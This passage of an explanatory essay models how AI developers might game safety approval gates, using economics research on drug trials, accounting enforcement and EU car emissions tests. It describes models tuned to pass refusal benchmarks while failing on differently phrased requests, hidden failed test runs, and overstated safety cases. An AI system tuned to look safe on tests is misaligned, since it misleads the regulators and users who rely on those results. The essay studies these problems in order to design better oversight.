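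For AI, the larger problem is that developers may not know whether their system is safe. Suppose a developer facing the 1% test from the earlier table thinks its system is equally likely to be sound or unsafe. A first run is clearly worthwhile, but each failure makes the developer more pessimistic, and it gives up after five. By then, an unsafe system has had a 4.9% chance of passing, almost five times the nominal 1%. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom have perfect knowledge, so the standard should probably be stricter. Their contract also ties the standard to profit, so a model with a small market would face an easy test even if it could cause a catastrophe.

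### How much testing a developer will pay for

A high standard can also discourage useful testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research continuously while a reviewer watches the results. Both start with the same estimate of the probability that the product is good, and update it as evidence arrives. The company gets approval if the estimate rises to the approval standard, and abandons the product if the estimate falls to a lower level where further research is no longer worth the money. The company chooses this lower level, and it abandons earlier when the approval standard is higher.

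The next table gives an invented example of this model, ignoring the cost of delay. Both sides start at 50%, and testing is expensive enough that a developer facing a 90% standard spends an average of 23% of the value of approval on it.

| Approval standard | Estimate at which the developer gives up | Average spending, as a share of *V* | Unsafe systems approved | Sound systems abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
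| 90% | 22% | 23% | 8% | 26% |
| 95% | 28% | 23% | 3% | 37% |
| 99% | 44% | 10% | 0.2% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 77%, so it never starts | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Raising the approval threshold from 90% to 95% leaves the amount of testing about the same, and the reviewer approves fewer than half as many unsafe systems. At 99%, testing drops by more than half because most developers give up after a little unfavorable evidence. Whether the 99% threshold is worthwhile depends on the harm from an unsafe release, but it has a drawback even for a reviewer that cares only about safety, since nobody learns much about systems whose developers stop testing.

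Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. If the company can apply only once, the reviewer approves as soon as the expected benefit is no longer negative. If the reviewer can keep asking for more research, it demands stronger evidence because the company pays for the research, and the company gives up sooner. The reviewer does better if it can commit in advance to a standard between these two, because the company is then willing to test for longer. The company also prefers this to open-ended demands. Henry and Ottaviani associate these arrangements with stages in American drug regulation, which by 1962 had moved from letting companies decide when to sell a drug to letting the FDA set standards in advance.

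The reviewer's preferred standard isn't always best for society, because the reviewer ignores the cost of research and the company's gain from approval. When research is expensive enough, society does better by letting the company apply once, even though the reviewer then approves more bad products. When approval is so profitable that companies would test almost anything, as in the example of Bates and colleagues, a regulator that counts everyone's costs may instead want a standard high enough to block research on unpromising products.

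In this model, the company doesn't need to commit to a test plan because the results become public as they arrive. If testing is nearly free and the company can apply only once, the outcome approaches that of Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model, in which the sender does commit. Henry and Ottaviani note that the company could also keep its results private until it applied, as long as it could prove them and the reviewer could see how long the research had lasted. A reviewer that doesn't know how much testing took place can't tell whether a success came early or on the 40th attempt.

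### What drug trials reveal

Drug companies have to register many of their trials, so researchers can look for missing results. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) analysed 12,621 results from 4,977 trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. P-hacking means adjusting or selecting analyses until a result counts as statistically significant. The paper compared phase II trials, which are usually small, with the larger phase III trials on which the FDA mainly bases its decisions.

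The trial results did not pile up just above the significance threshold, unlike the exam scores in New York. But in trials run by companies, the share of significant results rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III, while in trials run by universities and public agencies it stayed at about 35%. The increase looks suspicious, since companies have the most to gain from a good phase III result.

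There is an innocent explanation, however. A company that stops work on a drug after a poor phase II trial never runs phase III, so the drugs that reach phase III should do better. To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of the phase II trials and looked for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result, and gave more weight to the results of drugs that were likely to continue. They used the reweighted results to predict how many phase III results would be significant if companies hid nothing.

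| Sponsor | Increase from phase II to phase III | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 percentage points | 3.4 points, not statistically significant |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 percentage points | 18.4 points |

Selective continuation thus explains about 85% of the increase for the largest companies but only 29% for the smaller ones. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumped at the significance threshold and remained high beyond it, which suggests that these companies left out some insignificant results. Results for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no such jump. Adda and colleagues think that small companies may have more to gain from a good result and less reputation to lose.

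The unexplained part is only an indirect measure of hidden results. The method assumes that a drug with given characteristics should do as well in phase III as in phase II. Drugs that continue because of a lucky phase II result should do worse in phase III, so the method may underestimate the problem. Phase III trials are also larger, so they are more likely to detect a real effect. Adda and colleagues adjusted for trial size when estimating which drugs continued, but not for the extra power of phase III trials.

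The finding about large companies is useful for judging AI developers. A developer that drops weak models early will submit mostly good results even if it reports everything, so the reviewer needs the earlier results to distinguish this from selective reporting.

### Specifying tests in advance

A developer that states its tests, scoring rules and pass marks before it sees any results can't later choose the ones that make its results look good. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to detect, how they will sample test cases and their decision criteria. It also proposes that independent bodies keep some test sets secret.

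*Safety Under Scaffolding* followed this approach itself. Its plan set out the analysis in advance and treated any difference within two percentage points as practically no effect. Such a threshold prevents a developer from presenting a trivial improvement as meaningful just because a large sample made it statistically significant.

Specifying tests in advance doesn't stop a developer from trying tests in private and registering the ones its model passes. If the registered result has to come from a new run, a lucky private run won't help, but a test that consistently makes the model look safer than it is will still do so. A fixed plan may also miss new dangers, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its prespecified tests. Reviewers could accept unplanned tests if the developer labels them as unplanned, and still require it to report the planned tests in full.

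*Safety Under Scaffolding* describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a draft protocol for it by María Victoria Carro and colleagues.

### A register of every run

A complete register of test runs removes most of the benefit of repeating a test until the system passes. Suppose a safe system passes a run 80% of the time, an unsafe one passes 5% of the time, and the reviewer starts out thinking the two are equally likely. After a single pass, the reviewer should be 94% confident that the system is safe. That confidence should fall to 77% if the register shows one failed run before the pass, and to 41% if it shows two. If the developer needed 20 runs to get a pass, the full record would be overwhelming evidence that the system is unsafe.

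The register works only if someone can detect unrecorded runs. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and patients, but a developer can run an AI benchmark overnight on its own computers. Automatic logs would help if the developer couldn't edit them or test outside the logged system.

A register might also lead developers to test less, because counting every poor result against them would give them a reason not to look for problems during development. Adda and colleagues raise the same concern about drug trials and want researchers to measure the effect. One solution would be to let developers experiment freely but count every run of the final, registered tests. The reviewer would rely only on the final tests, and a lucky result from the experiments wouldn't carry over to those.

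AI seems to have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in the documents that companies publish with their models. Clearer reporting is valuable, but it can't by itself reveal the evaluations a company left out.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers can also choose which version of a model to report on. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for companies to test each model both without safeguards, so that it answers every request, and with the safeguards users will encounter. The first test estimates what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model, and the second shows how well the model refuses dangerous requests.

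They illustrated the difference with four models from 2024, using multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate dangerous knowledge and 39 openly dangerous questions to measure refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10% to 15%. A report on knowledge alone would make the two look equally risky, while a report on refusals alone would hide how much damage o1 could do if its safeguards failed. With only 39 questions, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large.

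Of the reports in the survey, only OpenAI's on o1 gave detailed results for both versions. Google reported dangerous capabilities only for a version with safeguards, and Anthropic reported them only for a version that rarely refused. Meta published a single sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks and didn't say which version it had tested. These practices may have changed since the survey.

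Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal tests are useful even if the model is incapable of causing harm, because they show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. They are replying to the objection that a safety case needs only one sound argument, so an incapable model's refusals are irrelevant. A simpler reply is that a developer that can choose which version to report will tend to choose the more reassuring one, and the reviewer can't tell whether the other results were bad or the developer never collected them.

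Reporting results with and without safeguards doesn't show how many times the developer tested each version. A version described as having no safeguards may also still have some. For example, some of the models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, did not explicitly require both results. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a comparison of risk with and without safeguards, but Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop it.

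### Reruns by the reviewer

A reviewer that reruns the test itself doesn't need to know how many attempts the developer made. In the earlier example with a 5% test, an unsafe developer spends $200 million on average to get a pass. If the reviewer always repeats the test, the system has a 5% chance of passing again, so the developer would spend $200 million for an expected return of $25 million.

The reviewer doesn't have to repeat every test. With a 5% test, rerunning about 63% of submissions is enough to make hidden repetition unprofitable. With a 2.5% test, rerunning about 21% is enough, because a developer who repeats the test until it passes spends $400 million on average. Sound developers would also fail reruns on about 6% of submissions instead of 12%. A moderately strict test with occasional reruns can therefore work better than an easier test with frequent ones.

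Rerunning a developer's tests can show that a result was due to luck, but not that the choice of test was biased. If the developer picked a benchmark on which its model happens to look safe, the reviewer will get the same reassuring result. To detect this, the reviewer needs its own tests, preferably ones the developer hasn't seen, and must run them on the version that users will get. It also needs enough access to the model; Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on.

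Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models themselves, with access to source code where necessary. They can rerun a developer's tests but don't have to do so before each release. A developer deciding whether to hide its failed runs would have to guess how often the authorities will rerun tests.

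## Real safety work or better-looking evidence

In the models so far, a system's safety is fixed, so a developer whose system falls below the threshold can only exaggerate or give up. In practice, the developer can also make the system safer, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or adding better monitoring. People who call for a stricter threshold usually hope developers will respond this way.

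Suppose a developer's system is *d* points short of the threshold. The developer improves the system by *x* points, at a cost of *kx*²/2, and overstates the system's safety by *y* points, at a cost of *cy*²/2, where *x* + *y* = *d*. Both costs are quadratic because each further point is harder than the last, since the developer makes the easy fixes first and a large exaggeration is harder to defend than a small one.

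1. One more point of improvement costs about *kx*, and one more point of overstatement costs about *cy*. The developer shifts towards whichever is cheaper until the two are equal, so *kx* = *cy*.
2. Since *x* and *y* add up to *d*, this gives *x* = *dc*/(*k* + *c*) and *y* = *dk*/(*k* + *c*).
3. The total cost is then *kcd*²/(2(*k* + *c*)).
4. The developer goes ahead if approval is worth at least that much. It gives up if *d* is larger than the square root of 2*V*(*k* + *c*)/(*kc*).

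With *k* = 3, *c* = 1 and *V* = 150, and money in millions of dollars, a developer 12 points short improves by 3 points and overstates by 9, at a total cost of $54 million. A developer 20 points short improves by 5 and overstates by 15, which costs $150 million, exactly what approval is worth. A developer more than 20 points short does neither.

A developer that was already short of the threshold therefore responds to each one-point rise by adding a quarter of a point of real safety and three quarters of a point of exaggeration. Once the gap passes 20 points, the developer stops doing either. The next table shows averages across all developers, using the same bell-shaped spread as before. The last column shows the results when overstating costs three times as much.

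| Threshold | Average improvement, *c* = 1 | Average overstatement, *c* = 1 | Average of each, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 60 | 1.7 points | 5.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 70 | 1.5 points | 4.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 80 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points | 0.3 points |

With *c* = 1, improvement and overstatement both rise until the threshold reaches about 64, then fall. A regulator that raised the threshold from 50 to 60 would see more safety work and more distortion in safety cases, and could find evidence for whichever view of strictness it already held. The rise and fall also fits Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, in which an achievable requirement produced safety work and one that was far out of reach lost its urgency.

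Raising *c* to 3 makes the split even, but the developer gives up at a gap of about 14 points instead of 20. At a threshold of 60, developers do more safety work as overstating gets harder. At 70 they do less as it gets harder, because many of them were willing to improve only if exaggeration could cover the rest of the gap. This loss may not matter much for the models themselves, since a developer that gives up doesn't release them. It matters more if the safety work would have carried over to later models, or if the company keeps using the unreleased model internally.

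Governments could make safety work cheaper, which lowers *k*, by paying for safety research or publishing safeguards that any company can use. If *k* falls from 3 to 1 while *c* stays at 1, the split is again even, but developers keep trying up to a gap of about 24 points. The effective standard is lower, though, because the largest exaggeration that gets through is about 12 points, compared with 7 when *c* is 3.

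Whether improvement and overstatement rise together depends on how the cost of overstating grows. If each point of overstatement cost $10 million, as in the basic threshold model, a developer with *k* = 3 would improve by 3.3 points and overstate the rest of the gap, however large. Past that point, a stricter threshold would increase only the overstatement, until the developer gave up.

Companies also have to motivate the people who do the work. *Accounting Standards, Regulatory Enforcement, and Investment Decisions* (Laux and Stocken, 2013) models a manager who searches for a promising project and then reports whether its quality meets an official standard. When the standard rises, the manager expects to misreport more often and pay more penalties. The directors then have to offer a larger bonus to make the search worthwhile, and the larger bonus makes misreporting more tempting.

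If a regulator can prove large violations more easily than small ones, raising the official standard still raises the effective standard, but the manager also misreports over a wider range. If the regulator can prove all violations equally easily, raising the official standard lowers the effective one, because the bonus has the stronger influence. An AI company that rewarded staff for successful releases could have the same problem after deployment approval became stricter.

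### Distortion through real business decisions

Making one kind of distortion harder can push people towards another. *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) distinguishes two ways in which managers influence the profits their company reports. In accounting earnings management, the manager leaves the business as it is and uses the discretion the accounting rules allow, perhaps by estimating optimistically how many customers will pay their bills. In real earnings management, the manager changes the business to change the figures, perhaps by putting off maintenance until January or offering discounts to customers who buy in December.

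In the second case the reported figures are accurate, but the company has usually lost money to produce them. Accounting standards often can't prevent this, because they provide no way to tell an ordinary transaction from one a manager arranged for the sake of the accounts.

In 2005, Ewert and Wagenhofer published a model in which tighter accounting standards lead to more real earnings management. Wagenhofer (2023) summarizes the reasoning in *Analytical research in accounting*. Tighter standards leave less room to manipulate the books, so investors can learn more from reported profits. The share price then responds more strongly to each dollar of reported profit, so the manager gains more by raising profits through real decisions.

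Suppose each extra dollar of reported profit used to add 50 cents to a company's market value and now adds 80 cents. If the manager's reward rises in proportion to market value, and the downside to the manager of distorting the business grows with the square of the distortion, the manager will distort it 60% more. Investors still get more informative accounts than before, but the manager runs the company less well.

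Wagenhofer says managers are commonly observed to substitute one kind of earnings management for the other, and lists two further explanations for this. Managers who want to reach a particular profit figure may choose the cheapest mix of methods, so they use more of one when the other becomes expensive. When rules are detailed, managers may also design transactions around them. Unlike these two, the explanation from 2005 predicts that reported profits become more useful to investors even as real earnings management increases, which researchers could test.

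Ewert and Wagenhofer conclude that standards which reduce managers' discretion can make society worse off, but this isn't a general argument for lax rules. In *Information versus Investment*, Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022) estimated a model in which managers can misreport profits and distort investment. The model implies that the best level of disclosure regulation is stricter than the level they estimated.

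### Tuning an AI system to its test

An AI developer can do something similar by training or configuring its system to pass a particular test. Suppose the reviewer sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and counts the refusals. The developer has trained the model on similarly worded requests, so the model refuses 99% of the requests in the test but only 80% when users phrase them differently. The developer has reported every run accurately, and the reviewer will get 99% again if it reruns the test.

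This kind of tuning resembles real earnings management because it changes the product itself and can make it worse. For example, a model that has learned to react to certain words may also refuse to help with harmless chemistry homework. This tuning differs from real safety work because the improvement doesn't carry over to the requests that matter.

Tuning is a third way for the developer to close the gap. If its cost also grows with the square of the points gained, at the same rate as real improvement, the three rates are 3 for improvement, 1 for overstatement and 3 for tuning. A developer 12 points short then improves by 2.4 points, tunes by 2.4 and overstates by 7.2. If the reviewer checks reporting more closely and so triples the cost of overstating, the developer does 4 points of each. Real improvement and tuning have both risen by 1.6 points, and a reviewer who sees only the test result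 can't tell them apart.

This arithmetic follows the cheapest-mix explanation. The 2005 mechanism applies less directly to a gate with a fixed threshold, because passing is worth *V* to the developer however much the reviewer trusts the test. It would apply if, after coming to trust a test, the reviewer accepted a good score in place of other evidence or allowed a wider release for a higher score. Registering tests in advance has a similar drawback, because a developer can tune to a test more easily when it knows exactly what the test will be.

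A rule against tuning would be hard to write because ordinary safety training also uses examples of dangerous requests. Accounting standard-setters face the same difficulty. The reviewer would do better to check whether the improvement appears outside the test, as two economists did for European cars.

### European car emissions

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The target was 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for the weight of the cars, and it was meant to reduce emissions by 18% by the time it became fully binding in 2015. No carmaker met it when the EU announced it. With unchanged cars, they would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle, according to Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*

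The official figures came from a laboratory test that carmakers paid outside facilities to run. The rules left room for carmakers to tape over the test car's seams, take off its side mirrors, over-inflate its tyres and calibrate the engine to run efficiently during the test's exact sequence of speeds.

*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) reports that the official emissions of the average new car fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011. Most carmakers reached the emissions target four years early. Average weight and power rose slightly, so the fall didn't come from selling smaller cars. Cars of a given size and power therefore either emitted less or only appeared to emit less.

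Reynaert separated the two possibilities by running the same analysis on two sets of figures:

1. He estimated how emissions depended on a car's power, weight and size, mainly by comparing different engine versions of the same model.
2. He measured how much emissions fell from year to year among cars with the same characteristics, and compared the pace before and after the announcement.
3. He did this with the laboratory ratings, which improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster after the announcement.
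4. He repeated it with emissions on the road, which improved only about 0.7 points a year faster.

He concluded from the difference that about 30% of the additional reduction was real and 70% was gaming, meaning it appeared in the official rating but not on the road.

The road figures came from Reynaert and Sallee, who used a Dutch fuel-card company's records of more than 250,000 drivers and 66 million visits to filling stations. At each visit the card recorded how much fuel the driver bought, and the driver typed in the car's mileage. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and this gap was fairly stable. By the 2014 models it averaged more than 50%. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in laboratory ratings since the policy began was false.

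The growth of the gap between the laboratory and the road after 2007 is much better evidence than the gap itself, which proves little because people drive with the air conditioning on and don't follow the test's sequence of speeds. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven wastefully, but they had no obvious reason to drive newer models more wastefully than older ones.

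The definition of gaming covers both overstatement, such as taping up test cars, and tuning, such as calibrating engines to the test, so the figures don't separate the two. It would also include a technology that engineers honestly expected to save more fuel on the road than it did. Several countries started taxing cars by their official emissions in the same years, so carmakers were responding to those taxes as well as the EU standard.

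If carmakers divided their efforts as the two-option model predicts, a real share of 30% means that *k* was about 2.3 times *c*, so the cost of real improvement rose a little more than twice as fast as the cost of gaming. This is a rough translation, but it suggests that the real share of 25% in the earlier example isn't absurd.

In Reynaert's simulation, the standard reduces actual emissions by 5%, even though every carmaker complies. The adjustment for weight gave makers of heavy cars an easier target, which made it much more expensive to comply by selling more low-emission cars. Reynaert estimates that the same target for everyone would have reduced actual emissions by 11%, because carmakers would have complied by selling more low-emission cars and improving their technology. Reynaert also finds that better enforcement would have saved much more CO₂, though at a higher cost to carmakers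 and buyers.

In simulations by Reynaert and Sallee, car buyers gain from gaming on balance, even when it misleads them about fuel costs, because honest compliance would have made cars more expensive or less attractive. The policy roughly tripled a single carmaker's gain from gaming when all its competitors were honest. AI customers may also accept a tuned safety test if it gets them a better model sooner, especially where most of the harm would fall on other people.

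To copy this method, a regulator would need to measure safety in actual use the same way before and after approval became stricter. Catastrophes are far too rare to use as the measure, but the regulator could count how often users get past a model's safeguards, or try new attacks on the released version. If test scores improved much faster than these measures, most of the improvement in scores would probably come from overstatement or from tuning models to the tests.

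### A weak standard for downstream companies

A standard can also make systems less safe even when nobody distorts the evidence. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies: a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose AI system and a "specialist" that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals.

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
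2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to bring the system to some level of safety.
4. The specialist pays to raise it further, or drops out, in which case neither company earns anything.

Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, so both companies invest in safety even without regulation. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

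Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which it already exceeds, and requires nothing of the generalist. The generalist can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist will add the full 0.40 on its own. The specialist still makes a small profit that way and would earn nothing by dropping out. The generalist saves its whole investment and loses only a little revenue, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

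With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in this way. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved, so it carries on as before. A minimum between 0.50 and 2 raises safety, but above 2 the companies can't cover their costs. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, where the companies also bargain over the revenue, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, a much smaller drop.

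Under the model's assumptions about costs and revenue, at least one weak safety standard applied only to the specialist provably reduces safety whenever the two companies share the revenue. The effect also appears in numerical versions of the model where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. It is smaller when the specialist keeps most of the revenue.

Requirements for both companies can work much better. In one example, the generalist must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00. Safety doubles compared with no regulation, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each benefits from the other's investment, but neither can trust the other to invest more voluntarily. The regulation commits both to doing so, which may help explain why some companies ask for it.

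The backfiring effect concerns investment and is not evidence that weak standards make developers less honest. Nobody in the model submits a safety case, and the regulator knows exactly how safe each system is. Safety falls because the generalist openly does less work while staying within the rules.

The two problems could still interact. In the example, the specialist has to add 0.40 instead of 0.25 because the generalist has stopped contributing. If the specialist could also overstate the product's safety, the larger gap would give it a reason to do so, and the product might not reach the minimum. Laufer and colleagues don't model that case, but it suggests that a gate for downstream companies should also include a check of how much safety work the original developer has done.

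## Detection, penalties and withdrawal after approval

Raising the threshold moves the falsification range up the scale, while closer checking narrows it. In the basic threshold model, each point of overstatement cost the developer $10 million. Suppose half of that is the work of producing a more reassuring result and half is the expected loss from getting caught. Approval is worth $100 million, the penalty is $400 million, and each point of overstatement raises the probability of detection by one percentage point. A developer that is caught loses the approval and pays the penalty, which leaves it $500 million worse off than one that is not, so each point adds $5 million to its expected loss.

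If the reviewer doubles the detection probability, each point costs $15 million and the range shrinks from 10 points to 6.7. At a threshold of 50, the share of developers that overstate falls from 34% to 25%, and the effective standard rises from 40 to 43.3. Raising the threshold to 60 instead would lift the effective standard more, to 50, but 34% of developers would still overstate. Closer checking also adds no requirements for a developer that already meets the threshold, as long as the reviewer doesn't condemn honest reports by mistake.

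### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer's system does not meet the approval standard, so an honest safety case would lead to refusal. Let *V* be the value of approval, *L* the penalty for a false safety case and *p* the probability that a false case is detected. An honest case costs *C*ₕ to prepare and a false one costs *C*f.

1. If the developer reports honestly, it gets no approval and is left with −*C*ₕ.
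2. If it reports falsely, it gains *V* with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p* it gets no approval and pays *L*. Its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *C*f.
3. Honesty pays at least as well if −*C*ₕ ≥ (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *C*f.
4. Rearranging gives *p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *C*ₕ − *C*f.

With *V* = $100 million, *L* = $400 million and equal preparation costs, the reviewer has to catch at least 20% of false cases. If a false case costs $20 million more to prepare than an honest one, 16% is enough. If an honest case costs $20 million more, because proper testing is expensive, the reviewer has to catch 24%.

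Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, start from the same two payoffs, but their printed condition reverses the preparation costs. This appears to be a slip, since the reviewer would then have to check more when falsification becomes more expensive. They studied AI agents rather than companies. In their experiment, one agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them. The second agent approved few bad trades at any level of auditing, and Bańka and Chudziak concluded that making the first agent submit specific, checkable claims mattered more than how often anyone checked them.

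The condition also assumes that the reviewer catches the false report before the developer has earned anything. If detection comes after the developer has earned three quarters of *V*, the required probability rises from 20% to 23.5%. The delay matters far more when penalties are small. With a penalty of $25 million, the required probability is 80% if detection is early, and even certain detection would not be enough if it is late. Developers may well earn much of a model's revenue early, before rivals release better models.

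Wrongful penalties can also deter honest developers. Leaving preparation costs aside, an honest developer with a sound system applies only if its chance of a wrongful penalty is below *V*/(*V* + *L*), which is also 20%. With a penalty of $1.9 billion, the reviewer would need to catch only 5% of false reports, but honest developers would not apply if they expected it to wrongly penalize more than 5% of honest reports.

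### What a heavy penalty can't do

A regulator can make up for rarer checks with a larger penalty, but only up to the amount the developer has to lose. If a start-up has only $50 million to lose and approval is worth $100 million, the regulator needs a 67% chance of detecting dishonesty to deter it, however large a fine the law allows.

Waiting for harm to expose a false claim works badly if the harm is rare. Suppose a developer conceals a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe, and only the catastrophe would reveal the lie. If approval is worth $100 million to the developer, the penalty would have to be about $1 trillion to deter the lie. Claims about what a model might do in several years are even harder to refute, because the developer can reply that the world changed.

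*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) studies a regulator that can punish a firm only after damage occurs and only up to a cap. It suggests that the regulator may find it easier to judge how carefully the firm investigated its product than to determine what the firm privately knew. An AI regulator would ask whether the developer ran the tests that a careful company would have run, and complete test records would make that much easier to answer.

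Penalties can also discourage the investigation that would reveal a danger. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. Whatever the firm learns becomes public. The regulator acts only after the product goes on sale, and it needs proof of harm to impose a fine.

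When the expected harm is modest, the regulator lets a product with unknown effects stay on sale, so investigating gains the firm nothing and exposes it to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product. The firm could avoid the ban by showing exactly how harmful its product is, but the fine that gives the regulator the right incentives takes the firm's whole profit. A firm that would earn $100 million has a reason to investigate if it expects a $60 million fine, but not if it expects a $100 million one.

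Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a government that wants firms to investigate must accept some otherwise inefficient decisions, such as lower fines for serious harm or bans without proof when the expected harm is small. An approval gate resembles a ban without proof, since a developer that hasn't investigated can't sell. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that nobody can easily modify the product once the harm is known. AI developers can often add safeguards, which gives them another reason to look for problems.

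A developer may also investigate thoroughly and then write less down. If it writes in its safety case that a monitor might miss certain attacks, a prosecutor can quote that statement after an accident. The safety case with the least legal risk might therefore contain few doubts, or few claims of any kind. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) raises a similar concern about accounting, where enforcing compulsory disclosures could have unintended effects on what firms disclose voluntarily.

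### How strong enforcement can make reports worse

Even if enforcement cost nothing, a government could have too much of it, according to Ewert and Wagenhofer (2016), in *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*. Their model has three players:

- The manager gets a bonus if the company's published report shows high earnings. When the accounting system shows low earnings, the manager can try to change the figure, and succeeds more often with more effort.
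- The auditor decides how hard to examine a favourable report. A successful audit reveals the company's true result, and the auditor corrects the report if it is wrong.
- The enforcer examines reports after publication. It may discover what the accounting system originally showed, but it never learns the true result. If it finds that the manager changed the figure and the auditor has no evidence to defend the report, the manager loses the bonus and the auditor pays a penalty.

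The auditor works only to avoid that penalty. Its risk of being penalized depends on the chance that the manager changed the figure and the chance that the enforcer finds out. Stronger enforcement raises the chance of discovery, so at first the auditor works harder. But it also deters the manager, and eventually so little manipulation is left that the auditor has almost nothing to fear and stops looking. Accounting systems also produce unintentional errors, which only the auditor can correct.

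The table gives an invented example of the model. The company does well half the time, and the accounting system wrongly records 20% of bad results as good. The manager's bonus stays the same throughout, whereas in the full model the owner adjusts it.

| Chance that the enforcer finds the original figure | Low figures the manager turns into high ones | Favourable reports on which the audit finds the truth | Published reports that are wrong |
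|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% | 42% |
| 30% | 29% | 48% | 11% |
| 70% | 12% | 51% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% | 32% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Manipulation falls with each row of the table, but the reports are most accurate at around 70%. Perfect enforcement is still much better than none in this example, so the result is a reason to stop short of perfect enforcement, not to enforce weakly.

Stricter enforcement can make reports less accurate if the accounting system often makes good companies look bad, because a manager who exaggerates is then sometimes correcting a mistake. In one of Ewert and Wagenhofer's examples, 18% of companies get a low figure despite having done well, and only 8% get a low figure because they have done badly. Changing a low figure to a high one therefore makes the report right more often than wrong, and every increase in enforcement makes reports less accurate. A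 safety test that fails many sound systems could have the same effect, though a regulator would do better to fix the test than to tolerate the exaggeration.

At an approval gate, an outside evaluator could act as the auditor and a regulator that checks its paperwork could act as the enforcer. The reversal depends on two assumptions, that the evaluator works hard only because it fears the regulator and that the regulator can see less than the evaluator. A government could make the first assumption less true by also holding evaluators responsible for missing a developer's honest mistakes. The journal version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2019), makes a slightly weaker claim, that strong enforcement can replace auditing rather than that it always does.

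Germany tightened its enforcement of financial reporting in 2005. *Enforcement, Managerial Discretion, and the Informativeness of Accruals* (2021) found that managers of listed companies used less discretion in their accounting estimates afterwards. This fits the prediction that enforcement reduces manipulation, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether reports become more accurate, because less discretion doesn't necessarily make them so.

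### Approval, withdrawal and liability

If a regulator can withdraw a bad model soon after release, a developer gains less from getting it approved. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares withdrawal with approval in advance and with liability, under which the company pays for harm. As in Henry and Ottaviani's earlier model, a company pays for research before release, but here evidence also keeps arriving afterwards. Everyone sees all the evidence, so the company can't falsify it. The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

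Under liability, the company pays for the harm a bad product causes as long as it stays on the market. Suppose society gains $100 million a year from a good product and loses $200 million a year from a bad one. If the company earned the full $100 million, charging it for all the harm would work perfectly, because its gains and losses would match society's.

If the developer earns only $50 million and other people get the rest of the benefit, full liability makes it too cautious, because it weighs a gain of $50 million against a loss of $200 million. A charge of $150 million a year instead leaves it with a loss of $100 million from a bad product. Its gains and losses are then in the same proportion as society's, so it withdraws the product at the right time. But they are only half as large as society's, so research is worth less to the developer than to society, and it abandons some products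 and releases others too early.

A regulator can order withdrawal once the evidence becomes bad enough, instead of charging the company for harm. The company then has more reason to keep researching than it would under a liability charge that led it to withdraw at the same point, because it doesn't pay for harm done before withdrawal. Under approval regulation, the regulator sets the evidence required for both release and withdrawal, and the company decides only when to abandon its research.

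The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company:

| Benefit to others | Best combination |
|---|---|
| None | Full liability |
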